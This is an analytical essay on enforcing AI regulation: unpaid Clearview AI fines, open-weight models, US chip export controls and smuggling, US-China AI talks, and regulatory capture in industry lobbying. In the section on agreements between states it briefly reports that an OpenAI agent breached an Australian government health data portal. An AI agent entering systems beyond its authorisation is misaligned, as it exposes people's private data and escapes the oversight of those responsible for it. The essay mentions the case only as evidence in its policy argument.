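Clearview AI, an American company, ignored European regulators. It copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for identifying the people in them. TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI* reports that regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it nearly €100 million in total for breaking EU privacy law. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb said that Clearview had not paid the fines and had no establishment in the EU. In June 2026 Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, still described the case as a test of European enforcement that was going badly.

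TRT World's *Dutch watchdog levies fine on Clearview over 'illegal database' of faces* reports that Clearview did not contest the Dutch fine of about $34 million and so lost its right to appeal. A company that expected to pay would probably have fought. The fines do not seem to have slowed Clearview. In a 2023 press release, it said its database held more than 30 billion images, and two years later it claimed more than 60 billion.

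Clearview has put more effort into contesting a British fine of £7.5 million. It won its first appeal in 2023, when a tribunal ruled that British regulators had no jurisdiction over a service sold only to foreign law enforcement. In October 2025 a higher court disagreed and sent the case back to the tribunal. If Clearview loses, Britain will still have to find a way to collect the fine.

European authorities do have some power over Clearview's executives and the organisations that might use its service. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands, which have more to lose than Clearview does, that they may not use the service. noyb has also filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could lead to prison for Clearview's executives. In the United States, where courts can seize its property, Clearview settled a privacy lawsuit in a deal that lawyers estimated could be worth more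 than $50 million.

Ireland's data protection regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, mostly on large technology companies, and collected barely €20 million, or less than half of one per cent. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) explains that a court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay. Google and Meta can delay payment, but they cannot escape it because they have offices and customers in Ireland. The delay still makes the fines a weaker deterrent.

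### Published weights

Openly published models are the hardest case for a national law, because people can use them in a country where no company sells them. This problem appeared on a small scale in September 2024, when Meta published the weights of image-processing models under a licence that gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. A careful European business had good reason to obey the licence, but someone experimenting at home could use a copy with little fear of being noticed.

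Governments can still pressure publishers, websites that host models and businesses that use them. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Chinese developers fear an American ban on their open models. A source at one leading Chinese laboratory thought it would be difficult to remove the models from the internet, but said the United States could make it illegal to download and deploy them. Such a law would probably deter many of the small American companies that use Chinese models for their low price, but it would do much less to deter a criminal who wanted one for hacking.

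#### How much delay a rule on closed models buys

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by about four months. At that lag, a capability that appeared in a closed model in January would be freely available in an open one in May. A standing rule that immediately blocked the public from using the capability would therefore restrict access for four months, or three if officials needed a month to react. A law that took eight months to pass, as the EU's Omnibus did, would arrive four months after the open version.

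In four months, software companies could use the restricted model to find and fix some of the weaknesses in their own software before attackers had anything similar. But restricting closed models cannot keep a capability out of circulation for long unless something also slows the open ones. Schneier similarly puts any American technical advantage at only a few months.

Epoch's figure is an average based on general benchmarks, so it leaves several things open:

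- The gap for a particular dangerous skill may be longer or shorter. Aisle needed only a smaller model to match Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, but other skills may depend more on a model's size.
- Developers have models that they have not released, so their most advanced private systems may be further ahead than the estimate suggests.
- Anyone who downloads a large model still needs expensive hardware to run it well, and a regulator may be able to reach whoever rents out that hardware.
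- A rule on closed models could itself slow the open ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers for training. If that material helps them to keep up, blocking access would widen the gap.
- Companies that publish their weights today may stop doing so, either because they want to charge for access or because their governments object.

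### American controls on chips

Chips are easier to control than weights because they are physical and only a few companies can make the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. The controls also cover many chips made abroad, because their makers depend on American technology.

Export controls on chips cost American companies a great deal. After the first controls, Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that fell just within the limits, and the government tightened the limits in 2023. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20. When the government required a licence for that too in April 2025, Nvidia stopped the sales, even though it estimated that it would lose about $8 billion in sales in a single quarter.

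Nvidia also lobbied, with some success. The government reversed its decision on the H20 in July 2025, and the following month Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25%. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, and Bessent attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips.

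Commercial pressure therefore moved the limit but did not remove it. American companies have kept their best chips off a huge market for four years, under two presidents with very different views on regulation. This is much stronger evidence that enforcement works than any AI disclosure law provides. But the controls apply to chips rather than AI models, and the government imposed them for national security reasons, which it may not see in a safety rule for American developers.

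#### Smuggling and rented computers

Smugglers also get chips past the controls. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty.

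A larger investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, while Megaspeed says it has complied with the law. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), the US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. Singapore and Malaysia have looked into the matter under their own laws, which helps the United States enforce its rules abroad.

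However, politics may have slowed American enforcement. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that Bessent said four government agencies wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department had not done so. Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without importing any. Singh reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap on 16 November 2026 with a rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets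 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports that the rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. Barik's *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* explains that it also covers subsidiaries registered elsewhere if the parent company is in one of those countries.

The limit is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, they would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese company could rent fewer chips from each of several providers, but the limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, and training one large model on unconnected sites is difficult. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, so nobody could judge the rule's effect by December.

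#### Whether the controls held Chinese developers back

Chinese developers have described a shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek now plans to train a model mainly on Huawei chips in 2027, according to Singh, but other large Chinese companies still rely heavily on Nvidia's software for training. Companies would also have little reason to smuggle chips or fly hard drives to Malaysia if they could easily get enough computing power at home.

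However, Kimi K3 came close to the best American models despite the export controls. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Nobody seems to have confirmed this independently. If true, the controls failed to keep the best hardware from the developers who mattered most, though they may still have limited how much of it those developers could use.

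The controls have probably made AI development slower and more expensive in China without preventing it. They have also encouraged China to make its own chips, and each success weakens the controls. Nobody can say how far Chinese developers would have got with unlimited access to Nvidia's products.

### Restrictions that need agreement between states

Borders weaken a national rule because a company can leave the market or move its work abroad. But the company gives something up by doing either, so the rule is still harder to escape than voluntary isolation was to abandon.

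How much one country can achieve alone depends on what its rule is for:

| Purpose of the restriction | What one country can achieve alone | Does it need agreement between states? |
|---|---|---|
| Make products safer or fairer for residents | A lot, if sellers want the market | No |
| Prevent accidents in domestic developers' tests | A lot at home, but nothing in foreign laboratories | Only to prevent accidents abroad |
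| Keep a dangerous capability from everyone | A delay, until foreign or open models catch up | Yes, for more than a delay |
| Limit the pace of AI development | Slower progress at home, and abroad if it controls the chips | Yes, to slow every leading developer |
| Limit military AI | Restraint by its own forces | Yes, to restrain rivals |

Countries most need to agree on AI restrictions when one country's refusal could defeat the restrictions' purpose. AI accidents can also cross borders even when no product is sold abroad. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. An Australian law on AI products might not have covered the American company's activity.

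Schneier thinks regulation has to be global and that this "feels like an impossible prospect". An agreement between the United States and China to limit the pace of development would cover most of the leading developers, but these two governments are also the most worried about falling behind each other.

#### Talks between the United States and China

China's Commerce Ministry said that China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super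 intelligence".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The next day he said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government had explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it.

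Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race, but notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

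At the start of December, the two governments had a dialogue, a planned incident channel and some general promises. These resemble the companies' nonbinding commitments more than a treaty, since neither side has said how it would detect a breach or respond to one. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. He thought China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

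Even the incident channel depends on national law, because a government cannot warn others about what its developers' agents have done if it does not know itself. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share.

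## Why established AI companies support some restrictions

Some companies restricted by an AI law have a reason to defend it. Much of the cost of obeying a new rule is fixed, so a small company pays about as much as a large one. Once a large company has hired lawyers and built testing systems, repeal saves it little and frees smaller rivals from a cost that might have kept them out of the market. The rule then acts as a regulatory moat, protecting established companies from new competitors.

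Isolation never had commercial defenders like these. A developer that kept its AI offline bore the whole cost and imposed none on its rivals, so dropping the precaution could only help it commercially. If large companies defend AI laws, those laws should last longer than isolation did. But a company that cares only about profit will defend a rule only if the protection from competition is worth more than the rule costs it, and such a rule may be too weak to achieve much.

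### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies can each gain a lot from a rule, while millions of customers share the cost. Suppose a rule earns five companies an extra $20 million each and costs 100 million customers $1.20 each. The customers lose more in total, but $1.20 is too little for any of them to campaign over, while each company gains enough to pay for a lobbyist.

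Economists call the result regulatory capture. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes in the United States. In 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline), according to *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how such rules win public support. Baptists in the American South campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors that day. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' arguments in public while privately accepting the bootleggers' support. The two groups did not have to cooperate. In a 1999 retrospective, Yandle argued that social regulation lasts when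 both kinds of group want it.

The investor Marc Andreessen applied this account to AI in a 2023 essay, casting safety campaigners as the Baptists and executives who ask for regulation as the bootleggers. His firm invests in AI start-ups, so he too has a commercial interest in the argument.

### When keeping a rule pays

Suppose complying with a safety law costs any developer $30 million up front and $10 million a year. The first year's $40 million is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, but 80% for a newcomer with $50 million. The newcomer will probably give up or sell itself to a larger firm.

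Once the large company has spent its $30 million, repeal would save it only $10 million a year. If repeal also let newcomers take 0.2% of its sales, the company would lose $80 million in revenue, or $20 million in profit at a 25% margin, so it would be better off keeping the law.

Now suppose the law also delays each new model, costing the company $2 billion a year in profit. Repeal would then save the company about $2 billion and cost it only $20 million in business lost to newcomers, so it will lobby against the law. Protection from newcomers is a reason to defend cheap rules, but it is worth far too little to make up for a serious limit on what the company sells.

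Many laws on the most advanced AI, including California's SB 53, exempt small companies, which reverses the effect. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would cover companies with $500 million in AI revenue, for models trained on at least $100 million worth of computing power (Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). Under a threshold like this, only the large company in the example would pay.

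A threshold can still discourage companies just below it from growing. A company whose revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million gains $20 million in sales but takes on $40 million in first-year costs.

An exemption for small companies also removes most of a large company's selfish reason to defend the law, because the law is not holding back small rivals that repeal would free. So the simple moat theory does not explain why OpenAI and Anthropic support laws with high thresholds. They may believe what they say about the danger, or they may have other commercial reasons. Such a law binds equally large rivals that spend less on safety, and it may head off a stricter one. It may also reassure investors, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

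### Market concentration after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on whether regulation shields established technology companies from competition comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that Italy used against ChatGPT. It took effect in May 2018 and covers companies of every size.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%. (Concentration here is the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares, so two vendors with half the market each score 0.5, and a split of 80% to 20% scores 0.68.) Much of the increase came from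 the growing relative shares of vendors owned by Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018, the changes had disappeared overall but persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*. They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect to six months after. Vendors in general lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its share of important markets such as advertising and analytics grew. Websites that the law did not cover also cut back on vendors, so they cannot serve as an unaffected comparison group, which makes the law's effect harder to measure.

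*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It estimates that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps then fell by about half.

These studies make it plausible that a technology law can help large firms at the expense of small ones, at least for a while. They are a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI, for several reasons:

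- The GDPR applies to a two-person app company, while the main duties of SB 53 do not.
- Websites probably dropped small vendors partly because they feared sharing the blame for a vendor's mistakes. AI customers might also prefer well-known suppliers for this reason, even if a law exempts the small ones.
- Building a leading AI model already costs so much that few companies can try. Compliance costs of $40 million would add little to that barrier.

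The studies also leave half of the theory untested. They examine who gained from the law, but not whether the winners then defended it.

### Which companies backed AI rules

OpenAI has changed its position more than once. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that an agency should license the most powerful models. In August 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047. Axios (2025) reported that by March 2025 the leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat developers that followed certain federal or European arrangements as complying with the state's rules.

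On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, asked Congress to require common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. He wanted the rules to cover only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable models. He also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but he did not propose in that statement giving any agency the power to block a model.

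OpenAI endorsed four California bills the same day. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had previously lobbied against some of them. All four had already passed the legislature, and Governor Newsom signed two of them that day, so OpenAI gave up little by endorsing them. Its broader call for federal rules is more significant because Congress had not yet decided anything.

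Anthropic has supported regulation more consistently, but within limits. In July 2024 it asked California to narrow the state's power under SB 1047 to act against a developer before any harm had occurred. After amendments, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed the milder SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature passed it. Anthropic's chief executive conceded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei 2026) that transparency laws and the other measures Anthropic had promoted were "not enough", and said they had felt like all that was possible.

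Meta has mostly opposed restrictions. It refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and in 2025 it set up political committees to support state candidates who favour lighter regulation. If rules simply protected established firms, Meta should welcome them as much as Anthropic does. But Meta has published the weights of many of its models, and rules written for companies that keep their models private could interfere with that. An established company's attitude seems to depend on how well a particular rule fits its business.

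### Money on both sides

AI companies and their investors also fought over regulation in the 2026 elections, through two networks of super PACs (American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums). Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants a "single national framework", a phrase the news outlet NOTUS calls a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. Its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Perplexity, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

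Public First was set up to oppose it and supports tighter rules. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave $40 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it went towards electing candidates (Anthropic, 2026). The first half of the money arrived in February. According to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, neither organisation initially disclosed the condition, and many news reports assumed that the money would fund campaigns.

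The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost, but the victory damaged Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million.

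| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter AI regulation | Light national regulation |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | More than $63 million (its own figure) | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates elected by early November | 10 | 41 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Some winners also ignored their sponsors' wishes. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

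Supporters of regulation spent at least as much as their opponents, whereas voluntary isolation never had a well-funded lobby. But opponents need less influence because, as NDTV Profit points out, a federal bill is much easier to stop or weaken than to pass.

### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a proposed standards body that would test models before release as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article on a partisan website that admires Sacks, quotes both remarks. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)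 that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else.

In October 2025, Amodei replied to Sacks that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they are among its most important customers. He added that SB 53 exempts smaller companies. Lehane argues that public standards would reduce the power of leading developers, because they already set their own safety rules. He also says federal rules should not entrench established firms or restrict open models in general.

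The exemption is a good answer to the claim that these laws crush small start-ups. It is a weaker answer to Le Pogam, whose complaint is about who writes the rules, and does not help a newcomer that grows quickly or has rich backers. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, takes a more moderate view in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many of the companies' safety views are "very genuinely held", but that commercial interests also matter a great deal because cheaper rivals are catching up. A company can have both motives. Sincere and selfish companies would support many of the same rules that burden them little, but their positions should differ more on rules that would hurt them.

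### Whether company support keeps laws weak

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October 2026. It would have required outside evaluators to assess the most advanced models. But according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.

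To block a dangerous model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have had to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. It would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, and prevented states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risks. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and escaped models better than those in the rival FRONTIER Act, but the draft much weaker overall.

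As the numerical example predicts, Anthropic proposed keeping duties close to what it already did and making it hard for anyone to take its products off the market. Safety campaigners, the Baptists of Yandle's story, turned against the draft at once. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

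On 30 November Amodei published proposals that would restrict Anthropic much more. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants regulators to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. States could add stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm. A much more capable new model could not help build its successors for at least 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, whereas Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days.

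That counts against the view that established companies defend only what they already do. But an essay is easier to write than a bill, and the essay came after six weeks of criticism. The draft is probably better evidence of what Anthropic would have accepted in October, since the company was showing it privately to the people who write laws. Its lobbying on the next federal bill will be more informative than either document, especially if the bill gives an agency the power to block a model and rivals try to remove that power.

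Company support could also make a weak law hard to improve. Klonick points out that any method of regulating AI will be hard to replace once adopted, even if it works badly, citing Europe's cookie notices as an example. She also thinks companies' dramatic accounts of their own models steer legislators towards the wrong remedies. She sees the Hugging Face attack as a failure of ordinary security at OpenAI, so she thinks independent audits of testing environments and liability for harm to others are needed more than a kill switch.

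*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes that Congress create an expert agency to enforce safety testing and promote competition. The agency could tighten its rules as models improve, without waiting for Congress. Companies could still try to capture it, as the airlines did with their board. Under Anthropic's October draft, only Congress could have strengthened the rules, and any company comfortable with them would have had good reason to lobby against a change.
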